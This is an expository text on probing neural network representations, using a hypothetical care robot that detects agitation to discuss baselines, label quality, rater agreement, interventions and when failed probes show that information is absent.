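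Another option is to measure how easily a probe can extract the feature. Voita and Titov proposed this in 2020, using a principle called minimum description length. Roughly, they count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A feature that a simple probe can read accurately takes fewer bits than one that needs a complicated probe.

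### When the agent's habits give the answer away

A robot's behaviour affects the people it observes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the representation influences the action, the action changes the situation, and the new situation produces the next representation. Suppose the care robot often speaks to people in the doorway, and this agitates some of them. A probe for agitation could then score well by detecting that the robot is near the doorway and about to speak.

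To check whether the probe relies on the robot's habits, the engineer can record clips while another policy controls the robot, such as one that chooses actions at random, and run them through the frozen network. If the probe's accuracy drops, it may have relied on those habits, but the drop could also come from unfamiliar views, because a random policy puts the camera in places where the trained robot rarely goes.

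In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, an early test of whether agents represent what others are about to do, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three simulated agents to cover three landmarks, one each. Each agent received 14 numbers, including the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The researchers then trained a linear probe on one agent's activations to predict where another agent would finish. Under the original training method, the agents had developed favourite landmarks, which made the probe's accuracy less informative. In one run, one agent finished at the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered all three, so a probe could do very well by always giving the same answer.

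Matiisen and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the agents' order in every training episode. Probes on the first hidden layer then predicted an agent's final landmark correctly 50% to 70% of the time, against 33% for guessing. If the three landmarks were equally common, that is a recovery score of 0.25 to 0.55. The first layer gave better predictions than the second layer or the 14 input numbers. The inputs already contained all the information, so the network had made it easier to read. But an agent's final landmark is only an approximate measure of its intention. An agent that is already close to a landmark will probably finish there, so the probes may have been detecting something much like distance.

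### Probes for the state of a partner

A more recent experiment used a hidden variable closer to activity level. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to make soup in a simulated kitchen. Each agent worked with partners that differed in how often they could act when preparing ingredients and when serving soup. The agent never received these speeds and had to infer them, but it could choose which task its partner worked on.

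The researchers averaged the agent's memory states from the start of an episode up to a given time and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed from these averages. At the start, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They improved as the agent spent longer with its partner, as expected if the agent was gathering evidence. Probe accuracy was much lower for agents that had trained without the power to assign tasks, lower even than for agents that had trained with only one partner. A partner's speed was therefore easiest to predict when the agent could act on it, which fits the earlier evidence that reward shapes what information a network keeps.

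Mon-Williams and colleagues split their data by run, so the same 46 partners appeared in both training and test data. This matters less than it would in a home, because the partners had no faces or clothes to recognise and differed only in speed. But the result doesn't show whether the probe would work for speeds outside its training data, and a care robot's probe has to work for people who differ in many other ways.

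Good average scores can also hide failures at the moments that matter most. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed driving policies for where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The policies received data about the vehicles and the road instead of camera images. Probes trained on the networks' activations predicted these positions better than probes trained on the raw inputs, as measured by F1 scores, which were used because some positions were much more common than others. Before collisions, however, a policy trained to imitate human drivers showed a clear signal for nearby vehicles only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The care robot's engineer should therefore score the probe separately on the first minutes of severe episodes, when a warning would be most useful.

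A probe can also predict what will happen next. Jeong and colleagues note that existing probes of robot models mostly read the current state, but a decision often depends on how an action would change that state. They trained probes to predict the future value of a physical quantity from the representation and a proposed action. On OpenVLA-OFT, linear probes were competitive with much more flexible ones. For the care robot, an equivalent probe would predict whether a person will become agitated if the robot speaks.

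### From decodable to used

A score well above every baseline on new people would show that agitation is decodable, but the robot might still not use it. To test whether the robot uses it, the engineer has to change something and see whether the robot acts differently.

One method, amnesic probing, removes what the probe reads. If w is the probe's list of weights, the engineer replaces each representation h with

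h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), then h·w = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25, so h̃ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum h̃·w is now 0 for every clip, so this probe can no longer tell agitated people from calm ones. A new probe might still find agitation along another direction, so researchers often repeat the step. If the robot's choices then change, and removing random directions has no such effect, the robot probably used the information. Barez and colleagues caution that if the choices don't change, the network may still have a redundant copy or another route to the same behaviour. Removal can also damage other features that share the direction.

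Another method pushes the representation along the probe's direction. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* does this in a middle layer of IRIS and measures how much the model's predictions change. For the ball's position, the size of the push and the size of the change had a correlation of 0.97, which the paper treats as confirmation that the network uses the representation. This is weak evidence, because a bigger push in almost any direction that affects the output would cause a bigger change. The study reports no comparison with random directions, and it did not measure whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

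Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how researchers used probes to find where a network that played the board game Othello represented the colour of each piece. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. Because the moves changed to match the new colour, they are much better evidence that the network uses this representation than just any change in its moves would be.

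Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test on their driving networks. They altered the representation of another vehicle, either to make its predicted position overlap with the car's path or to correct a wrong prediction. They then measured the effect on the car's planned route, as decoded by a second probe on a later layer, and not on how a car drove. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for a third model.

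The engineer could shift the care robot's representations of clips of calm people in the "agitated" direction and count how often the robot waits. Suppose it normally waits in 40% of calm clips and 70% of agitated ones. If the shift raised waiting in calm clips to 65%, while random shifts of the same size left it between 38% and 43%, the robot would very likely be using that direction to decide when to wait.

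The engineer can also change the scene instead of the network. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) does this for six driving policies by editing a pedestrian out of the camera image and measuring how far the planned path moves. It compares this with how far the path moves when the scene is edited to look like night, which shouldn't change the correct path. A policy that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should respond much more to the first edit than to the second.

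A test of the care robot could use three recordings of an actor in the same armchair and the same clothes. In the first, the actor sits calmly. In the second, the actor plucks at a sleeve and half stands up. The third repeats the calm scene with the curtains drawn. If the robot's choices changed with the restlessness but not with the curtains, that would be good evidence that it responds to visible restlessness, though not necessarily to distress.

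## What can finer annotations reveal that coarse ones miss?

A probe learns the distinctions in its labels, so if the labels are too coarse or often wrong, the probe can score badly even on a layer that represents the person's behaviour well.

### Labels that merge unlike states

The label "active" covers both someone exercising in front of the television and someone pacing in distress. In an invented set of 1,000 clips from the care robot, 600 show people who are still, 200 show exercise and 200 show distressed pacing. Suppose that one activation in the layer is 0 for a still person, +1 for exercise and −1 for pacing, and that the other activations carry no information about movement. If a logistic regression is trained to separate "active" from "still", a weight of w on this activation fits the clips exactly as well as a weight of −w. Since the loss has a single minimum, the best weight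 must be zero. The probe therefore labels every clip "still" and is right 60% of the time, the same as the baseline. If the labels are "still", "exercise" and "pacing" instead, a linear probe on the same activation classifies every clip correctly.

A small nonlinear probe could have found the difference even with the coarse labels. But no probe can tell exercise from stillness if the layer represents them identically and distinguishes only distressed pacing. The best possible score for "active" is then 80%, because the layer represents the 200 exercise clips as still, while the best possible score for "distressed" is 100%.

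A label can also cover too much time. Suppose a person is agitated for four minutes of a 20-minute visit, and the engineer labels all 120 of the visit's ten-second clips "agitated". Only 24 of them show agitation. If another 120 clips come from a calm visit, a perfect detector of agitation would match 24 + 120 of the 240 labels, or 60%. A probe that only identified which visit a clip came from, perhaps by the light, could score 100%.

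### How wrong labels lower a score

Let a be a probe's true accuracy on a yes-or-no feature, and suppose a fraction e of the test labels are flipped at random. The probe agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e = 0.15, a perfect reader scores 85%, and a reader that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. An engineer who knows e can compute the true accuracy as a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), so a measured 71% corresponds to a true 80%.

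These labels also change the baseline's score. If 30% of clips show agitation, always answering "calm" is right 70% of the time but scores 64% on these labels. The recovery score is the share of the baseline's errors that a reader removes. For the perfect reader it is (0.85 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.58, which could easily be mistaken for the score of a half-encoded feature.

Flipped labels in the training set also make the right direction harder to find. When half the clips are agitated and a fraction e = 0.15 of the labels are flipped, the average difference between the two labelled groups shrinks to 1 − 2e = 0.7 of its true size. The engineer then needs about twice as many clips (1/0.7²) to find the direction equally precisely.

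The formula assumes that the labels' errors are independent of the probe's. If the 90% reader made all its mistakes on clips that the raters also got wrong, it would agree with 95% of the labels and look more accurate than it is. If it never erred on the same clips as the raters, it would agree with only 75%.

### How people rate agitation

Staff using the Cohen-Mansfield inventory, which wasn't designed for short clips, rate how often each of 29 behaviours occurred over the previous two weeks, from 1 for "never" to 7 for several times an hour. Totals therefore run from 29 to 203. Researchers usually treat a total above 45 as clinically significant agitation, according to *Relationship between speaking English as a second language and agitation*. A resident who paces, tries to leave and is generally restless several times an hour, and does nothing else on the list, scores 3 × 7 + 26 = 47.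 So does a resident who only screams, hits and kicks that often. A yes-or-no label would class both as agitated, although videos of them would look very different.

Agreement between raters on this inventory is fairly high. *The Effects of Hand Massage on Stress and Agitation* cites inter-rater reliability of 0.82 to 0.92, and *Discomfort and agitation in older adults with dementia* gives a correlation of 0.72 for the French version. But nurses who agree on a patient's agitation over two weeks can still disagree about a particular ten-second interval.

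Intensive care staff use the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale to describe a patient's present state with one number. *The impact of sedation and analgesia scores on prognosis* describes the scale as running from +4 (aggressive and violent) through 0 (calm) to −5 (no response to voice or touch). A score of +1 means anxiety with slight movement, and +2 means agitation with intense movement. Because distress and movement rise together on this scale, it has no natural score for a patient who is very distressed but hardly moving.

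*Inter-rater Agreement of Richmond Agitation Sedation Scale Assessments in Adult Patients* (Fuchita, Pattee et al., 2025) measured agreement on the Richmond scale under favourable conditions. In 79 encounters, a bedside nurse and two trained investigators observed the same patient simultaneously and scored independently. The two investigators gave the same score 70% of the time, but all three raters agreed only 35% of the time.

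Many of the disagreements were small, which is why the researchers also report a weighted kappa. Kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 5% of clips agitated, they would agree on 90.5% of clips by chance, so 95% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, was 0.80 between the two investigators and 0.62 to 0.63 between an investigator and a nurse.

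These figures may not hold for agitated patients. Most of the patients were sedated, −5 was the most common score, and nobody recorded a +3 or +4. Agreement was best at the deepest levels of sedation. The nurses also scored patients more than half a point higher than the investigators on average, and the noise formula doesn't account for a consistent difference like this. In four encounters, raters commented that the patient's state was fluctuating, in one case between +2 and −2, but the form allowed only one score.

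### How video studies labelled their clips

Mishra, Iaboni and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-protecting behaviours of risk detection in people with dementia using videos*, used 600 days of recordings from a dementia unit in Toronto. Nurses noted episodes of agitation in their charts, and researchers then searched the video within 15 minutes of each reported time to mark when the episode started and ended. They identified both times for 305 of the 411 reported events.

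The experiment used one participant and one camera. The networks were trained to reconstruct five-second windows of normal activity, on the theory that they would reconstruct agitation badly. The nine hours of test video contained only 22.55 minutes of agitation or aggression, so a single "agitated" label for the whole video would have been wrong for about 96% of it.

Their best network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, meaning that it scored a random window of agitation as more unusual than a random normal window 82% of the time. But because agitation was so rare, most alarms would have been false. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects false alarms more directly, was at most 0.141, against 0.049 for guessing. A network that examined each frame separately did slightly better on most inputs than one that combined frames over time. The researchers attribute this to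 people and large objects moving through the corridor. So a network can detect agitation successfully without representing movement.

Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*, report much higher scores. They took start and end times from the video because they considered nurses' notes too inaccurate. They extracted body joint positions for ten participants, and their best network classified 30-second windows with 95% accuracy.

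That figure is probably too high for new recordings. The windows moved forward one second at a time, so neighbouring windows shared 29 of their 30 seconds. The researchers split them at random between training and test sets, so nearly every test window would have had a near-copy in the training set. Each participant's data also included 20 to 32 minutes of agitation and more than nine hours without it. If the video windows had a similar mix, always answering "not agitated" would have been right about 95% of the time, although the network's reported recall of 98% suggests it did more than give that answer every time.

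### A finer scheme for the care robot

The engineer could have two raters score each ten-second clip separately, without knowing what the robot did next:

| Raters record | Scale | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0 (still) to 3 (vigorous) | Fidgeting from pacing |
| Distress | 0 (none visible) to 3 (severe) | Exercise from distressed pacing |
| Onset and end of an episode | Nearest second | Calm and agitated parts of one visit |
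| Confidence | 1 (guess) to 3 (certain) | Unclear clips from clear ones |

Each rater would need about five and a half hours to watch the 2,000 clips from the hypothetical study of 20 people once. Raters could also name the type of movement as well as score it. *Research progress in agitation early warning monitoring and new technologies* lists repeated hand grasping, trunk twisting and attempts to sit up as signs that networks learn to recognise in hospital video.

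It is practical to score behaviour and emotion separately. In *A randomized, controlled cross-over trial of dermally-applied lavender (Lavandula angustifolia) oil*, an observer recorded every minute whether a chosen behaviour was present and which of six emotions predominated. Kappa between raters was 0.98 for behaviour and 0.92 for emotion. The robot's raters would find this harder, because the observers in the trial knew in advance which behaviour to look for in each resident.

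Onset times matter more as clips get shorter. If a rater records a two-minute episode one minute late, six of its twelve ten-second clips are labelled "calm" and six calm clips are labelled "agitated". Accurate times also make it possible to compare clips of the same person just before and just after the onset, in the same clothes, room and light. This is a better comparison because a probe that has only learned to recognise people or times of day can't tell those clips apart.

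A second rater helps to estimate the error rate. If each rater errs independently on a fraction e of yes-or-no labels, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them, which is 25.5% when e = 0.15. Where they agree, only 3% of the labels are wrong. Dropping the disputed clips therefore leaves cleaner labels, but it can also make a layer look better organised than it is, because those clips are often the hardest. It's safer to report the probe's score with and without them. The confidence scores help too, because label noise can't explain why a probe fails on clips that both raters found obvious.

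The main drawback of finer labels is fewer examples of each kind. Four levels of movement and four of distress make 16 combinations, with an average of 125 clips each, but "severely distressed and still" might have only three. The engineer may have to train the probe on broader groups and use the finer labels to see where it fails.

### Detail that survives coarse training

Finer labels are useful only if the network kept the finer distinctions, and there is some evidence that image classifiers can keep them. However, when a classifier trains well past the point of making no errors on its training data, the last hidden layer's representations of images with the same label converge towards a single point. This phenomenon, called neural collapse, would seem to erase the finer distinctions.

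In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) examined what remains after this collapse. They merged the ten classes of a standard photo dataset in pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels. A plot of all the representations showed five clusters. But when they plotted one merged class at a time, each split clearly into its two original classes, even after the network had made 1,000 passes through the training data.

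To measure this, they used a clustering algorithm to split each merged class in two, then trained a linear probe on the resulting ten groups. They used the true labels only to match the groups to class names and to score the result. The probe identified the original ten classes in new photographs with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

Airplanes and dogs, however, look very different. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on natural categories, similar members of a category blurred together. Within one group of vehicles, the network separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses and trains, but not from each other. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. Exercise and distressed pacing may be similar enough to blur together too. One of the three network designs the researchers tested, VGG, showed no fine structure even for the merged pairs.

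Fine detail can also lie in directions that a plot of the main classes doesn't show. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match images of organisms to their taxonomic names. After training, its representations still kept differences among members of the same species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species.

### When training removes the detail

Coarse training gives a network no direct reason to keep finer distinctions. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss for fine labels into the loss for coarse labels plus a within-class term. Suppose a classifier gives a clip of distressed pacing an 80% chance of being "active", and a 75% chance of being pacing if it is active. The fine-label loss is

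−ln(0.8 × 0.75) = −ln 0.8 − ln 0.75 = 0.22 + 0.29 = 0.51

Training on coarse labels reduces only the first term, 0.22. The second term would push the network to distinguish pacing from exercise, but it is part of the loss only if the network itself trains on fine labels. Training a probe on those labels does not change the frozen network.

Some training methods suppress finer distinctions. Supervised contrastive learning pulls together the representations of all images with the same label and pushes the rest apart. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a network this way on 20 broad categories, each containing five classes, and used a linear probe to identify the 100 classes. Probe accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, ending at 26%. A layer that kept only the broad category would allow 20% accuracy,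 so little of the finer detail remained in a form that a linear probe could use.

Xue and colleagues proved, for a linear model, that minimising this loss doesn't by itself erase the finer classes in new data. The solution with the smallest weights does erase them, and they conjecture that ordinary training tends towards such simple solutions. When they added a second loss that treats every image as its own class, the probe's accuracy rose to 41%.

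The balance between those two losses determines how far the classes collapse. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out the ideal arrangement for m classes of n images each. The cosine similarity between two images of the same class is

1 − δ² · mn / (mn − 1)

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the mix of losses. With two classes of two images, the similarity is 1 when δ = 0, so each class is a single point. When δ = 1 it is −1/3, and all four images are equally far apart. The theorem assumes that the layer has enough dimensions for such an arrangement.

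Earlier layers may also be affected, since *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that neural collapse appears in them to varying degrees. None of these experiments used an agent trained by reward. The care robot's three actions may work somewhat like coarse labels, but its training does not explicitly pull together the representations of clips that call for the same action.

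### Intensity in wearable-sensor data

A network can learn to represent activity level without activity labels if its training task depends on movement. Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning for Human Activity Recognition*, trained a network on ten-second recordings from wrist sensors worn by about 100,000 people. The network had to detect whether the researchers had reversed a recording, shuffled its parts or changed its speed.

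The researchers then plotted the features with UMAP, coloured by activity and intensity. Similar activities lay closer together than in plots of the raw signals or of an untrained network's features. Sitting and lying down were separate from jogging and sports. The plot could not have shown this range if the only labels had been "active" and "inactive".

But the study used no images, and its network had advantages over the care robot's. Its input was ten seconds of movement data, with no furniture or television in it. The researchers also favoured recordings with more movement, because a still recording looks the same when reversed. The study shows that activity intensity can organise a learned representation, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a network trained on camera images with a reward that ignores activity.

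### Labels written by other models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, could label thousands of the robot's clips cheaply, but it may miss the same things as the robot. Suppose 30% of clips show agitation, and in a third of those the only sign is slow rocking. If the labelling model is given only a few frames from each clip, it may label all of those rocking clips calm. If the robot's layer doesn't encode rocking either, a probe could match the model's labels perfectly but be right on only 90% of clips and miss a third of the agitated ones.

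Such a model might also base the label "restless" on the time of day, and a probe that had learned only the time of day would then match its labels more often than it should. To make shared errors less likely, the engineer can give the labelling model input the robot lacks, such as the full ten seconds at a high frame rate or data from a motion sensor.

Human checks need to include clips the model labelled calm. In *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, an automatic system flagged unusual sensor readings, and clinicians contacted carers to check whether each alert was agitation. This catches false alarms but can't reveal an episode that never triggered an alert. Badawi and colleagues' system has a similar weakness, because it adds its own detections to the training data once a psychiatrist has confirmed them. If people instead labelled 300 randomly chosen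 clips from the care robot, they would expect to find about 30 of the missed rocking clips.

### What better labels cannot restore

Better labels can raise a probe's score by correcting errors or by marking a distinction that the layer represents. They can't help a probe recover movement that the stacked frames covered too little time to show or that the layer discarded, however precisely two raters timed it.

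## When does a failed probe show that the information is absent?

Suppose the care robot's engineer has careful labels for activity level and trains a linear probe on the last hidden layer. The engineer then tests the probe on 200 clips of people who were not in the training data, half calm and half active. The probe gets 52% right, where guessing would get 50%. Either the layer contains no information about activity, or it does and the probe failed to find it.

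One successful probe can show that a feature is present, provided it beats the baselines on new people. Showing that a feature is absent would require ruling out every possible probe, and an engineer can try only a few. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a failed linear probe is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the feature isn't linearly decodable at the chosen layer and position. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

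### Why samples alone cannot prove absence

An engineer might hope to avoid the choice of probe by measuring mutual information directly. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on this. They considered any method that takes N samples and returns a number that is, with 99% probability, no higher than the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. With at least 50 samples, such a method will almost always return at most

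2 ln N + 5

in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Their proof takes a distribution with very high entropy and builds a second one with much less. The two produce the same kind of sample unless some rare outcome turns up twice, so a cautious method can't report more information than the second distribution could have.

This limit matters when the true information is hundreds of bits. With 2,000 clips, the limit is about 29 bits, and a calm-or-active label carries at most one, so the theorem doesn't rule out the engineer showing that information about activity is present.

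To show that the layer has no information about activity, the engineer would need an upper limit on that information, and therefore a lower limit on H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about activity that remains once the layer is known. A trained probe gives only a lower limit on the information. McAllester and Stratos compare proving a lower limit on entropy to proving that no superintelligent predictor could exist, and they aren't surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

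Suppose all 2,000 clips have different representations. The labels might be coin flips unrelated to the layer, in which case the layer carries 0 bits about each label. Or the layer might determine every label through a lookup table with random-looking entries, in which case it carries 1 bit. Because no representation occurs twice, both possibilities produce the same data, and no analysis of these clips can tell them apart.

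Neither the robot nor the engineer could use such a table, so the engineer can reasonably ignore it and assume that similar representations tend to go with similar activity levels. A failed probe then shows only that no reader of a reasonable size finds the feature. To also rule out the table, the engineer would need to find the same representation with different labels.

### How much repeated failure counts

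In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child's failure doesn't show that an adult would fail. Yetman therefore recommends trying many different probes. If they all fail, this is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the network has no information about the feature or anything correlated with it.

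A probe's failure is stronger evidence that a feature is absent when the probe rarely misses features that are present. Suppose an engineer considers presence and absence equally likely and tries three probes, each of which would miss a feature that is present 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time, so three failures raise the probability of absence to 97%. If all three miss the same cases, the probability is only 77%, the same as after one failure.

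A study of small networks with a known readout shows that probes can share a weakness. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained networks that pack many on-off features into fewer units, with an output layer that indicates which features are on. They then fitted linear probes to the activations that feed the output layer. The output layer is a set of weighted sums, so a linear probe could have matched it exactly.

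The researchers fitted probes using three training methods and six strengths of penalty on large weights, then kept the probe that did best on validation data. In all 80 networks that had at least 100 units and were trained with a loss based on the fourth power of the errors, the selected probe scored lower on that data than the network's own output layer, so the fitting procedure had missed a better readout. With 400 units, the output layer could reliably handle two more simultaneously active features than the probe could.

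In untrained networks, by contrast, the fitted probes clearly beat the network's own readout, so the comparison doesn't simply favour the network. Borobia and colleagues call the result in trained networks a search failure but don't know the cause. The search may have been too coarse, or the loss used to fit the probes may favour weights other than those that best recover every feature exactly.

The probes fell short, but they still recovered much of what the output layer did. Even so, the result suggests that the consensus gives linear probes slightly too much credit. A failed linear probe shows only that one fitting procedure didn't find a way to decode the feature, which may still be linearly decodable.

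Language models allow a test with more varied decoders. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, gave six models 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf averaged a model's activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. Adding the difference to the activations for a new prompt often made the model perform the task. Nadaf also tried to read the answer from the unaltered activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations from earlier layers.

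In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded more than 10% of the time, but the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten guesses no more than 10% of the time. Nadaf then trained a two-layer nonlinear probe, which recovered the answer in five of these ten cases. In one of the five, where the task was to give a word's first letter, top-ten accuracy rose from 8% with the logit lens to 91% with the probe, while a control probe trained on shuffled answers reached 35%. In the weakest of the five, top-ten accuracy rose only from 6% to 12%.

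Nadaf concludes that the five recovered answers were encoded nonlinearly. This may be right, but the new probe, unlike the logit lens, was also trained on the answers. The study includes no linear probe trained on the same answers, so the training may have mattered more than the nonlinearity.

The other five cases remained unreadable, but that isn't good evidence that the information is absent. If Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem applies to these models, the activations at the last position identify the whole prompt, which determines the expected answer, so the information is present in all ten cases. The probes also had little training data, only 80% of the 60 to 95 words in each task.

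Three of the five unreadable cases involved naming an object's colour, where the test could hardly have succeeded. Ten guesses cover most common colours, so the control probes scored 88% to 99% on this task across the six models, which left almost no room for a real signal to score higher. Without the control, however, the real probes' scores of 82% to 88% would have been mistaken for successes on all six models.

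Both studies give more reason to think that evidence from repeated probe failure can be overturned than to think that it is strong. Such failure is strong evidence that the information is absent only when the probes differ in how they might fail and each could have detected the feature under the test conditions.

### Agents that earn reward from a hidden state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) includes such checks in its study of reward-trained agents. The agents see symbols instead of images, so the experimenter knows the hidden state exactly at every step.

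Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that changes state when it receives a symbol. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control and how much time remains, but never the machine's state. It earns 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 if not. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the accepting state is even.

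Because the machine is known, Allchin could compute the best possible success rate. If V(q, r) is the chance of success from state q with r steps left, then

V(q, r) = ½ · max over a of V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + ½ · average over a of V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

where δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. In the parity task, an agent that controls the last step can always make the count even, and otherwise it succeeds half the time, so the best rate is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best rate. An agent that scores 0.67 has therefore learned nothing useful.

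Next, to test what the network could hold, Allchin trained a copy of the agent's recurrent network directly on the true states, using sequences from random play. On the main tasks, the copy identified the state with 100% accuracy, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. So if a reward-trained network of the same design doesn't represent the state, the cause must be its training, not its size or inputs.

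Allchin then froze the reward-trained agents and fitted linear probes for the state, using the same recovery score as for the care robot, with a majority guess as the baseline. Some probes used sequences from the agent's own play, and others used random play with the same frozen network. The agent's own play can raise the score by keeping the machine in a few easily guessed states. For a task that tracks remainders after division by five, recovery fell from 0.48 on the agent's own play to 0.26 on random play.

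These measurements distinguish two problems. In a "perception gap", the network could hold the state but the trained agent's recovery score is below 0.5. In a "planning gap", the probe recovers the state but the agent earns less than 85% of the best possible reward. Of 153 newly generated automata, 106 had a perception gap, 21 had a planning gap and 26 had neither.

Changing the probe or its data made little difference to the number of perception gaps:

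| Probe and data | Automata with a perception gap | How many of the original 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, agent's own play | 106 | 106 |
| Nonlinear, agent's own play | 103 | 103 |
| Linear, random play | 112 | 102 |
| Nonlinear, random play | 109 | 100 |

This is better evidence of a real gap than a single failed probe, because the directly trained copies show that the information was available and that the network could represent it. But a probe can score below 0.5 and still recover some of the information. With a threshold of 0.3, the number of gaps falls from 106 to 86, so in 20 cases the probe recovered a fair amount. The nonlinear probe also had only one hidden layer, and a network that stored every symbol would contain the full state even if neither probe could compute it.

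Perception gaps appeared in 86 of the 103 automata where no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, and in 20 of the other 50. In parity, for example, even and odd are equally likely after a single random symbol, so the final reward gives almost no information about whether an earlier choice was good. Allchin offers this as a possible mechanism for the gaps, not as a proof that such tasks can't be learned. Allchin also chose the mix of automata to include enough of each type, so the overall rate of 106 in 153 shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

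Reward alone couldn't show whether an agent was tracking the state poorly or using it poorly. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward, although the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class. This agent needed to make better use of the state. On a task based on barcode checksums, the agent earned 18% and the probe was only 3 points above the same baseline, so the agent had barely learned to track the state.

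An agent with a planning gap may still use the state. On a similar task, Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state. Across five training runs, the agent switched to the action that suited the new state in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size.

Allchin also closed the gap on the division-by-five task by changing the training:

| Training | Share of best reward | Probe's lead over a majority guess |
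|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With an extra symbol that leaves the state unchanged | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| With a clue that reveals the state 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| With the same clue, and training to predict it | 0.93 | 0.47 |

A network trained to predict the true state alongside its reward had a lead of about 0.47, so the combination in the last row closed the gap completely. Most of the improvement came from the clue, which changes what the agent observes as well as how it learns. Prediction training helped more on longer sequences, where it raised the share of best reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

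The care robot can fail in more ways than Allchin's agents. The agents receive every symbol intact, and the symbols determine the state exactly, but a few camera frames may not show how active someone is. The engineer therefore has to check the camera's input before attributing a failure to the training.

### Decoding the same labels from somewhere else

The engineer can check the labels and frames by training a separate network to predict the labels from only the stacked frames that the robot receives. If this network is 85% accurate on new people, the labels are usable and the frames show activity. A probe that is only 52% accurate on the last hidden layer then points to a loss inside the robot's network. The engineer can narrow down where this happens by fitting probes to each earlier layer, because a layer can't add information that its inputs lack. If accuracy is 80% after the second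 layer and 55% after the third, the third layer either discarded the feature or made it harder to read.

If the separate network also fails, the frames may not show activity, or the network may have had too little data. In the barcode task, Allchin nearly mistook a lack of data for a limit of the network's design. The directly trained network didn't fully learn the state from the default 10,000 samples, but it reached 100% accuracy with 104,000. The care robot's engineer could also show people only the frames the robot receives. If they can tell who is active, the frames contain the information.

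### Planting a signal of known strength

If the probe succeeds on the input, the labels are usable, but the probe might still be unable to find a weak signal among the last layer's activations. The engineer can test this by planting one. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding patterns in genetic sequences, includes a control of this kind, which creates artificial labels from five real features and checks whether the analysis finds them. A negative result on the real labels is informative only if the analysis can recover a planted effect of comparable size.

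*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. A detectability threshold shows when to trust a probe's failure, complementing control tasks, which test whether to trust its success.

For the care robot, the engineer can shuffle the activity labels, then add a fixed shift along a random direction to the activations of every clip now labelled "active". The clips' original variation stays in place, and the engineer knows how strong the signal is. In the earlier invented layer with 512 activations, the simple probe based on the difference between the two groups' averages would score roughly as follows on new clips:

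| Size of the shift | 100 training clips per group | 1,000 per group | 10,000 per group | Best linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 56% | 64% | 68% | 69% |
| 2 standard deviations | 70% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 standard deviations | 85% | 92% | 93% | 93% |

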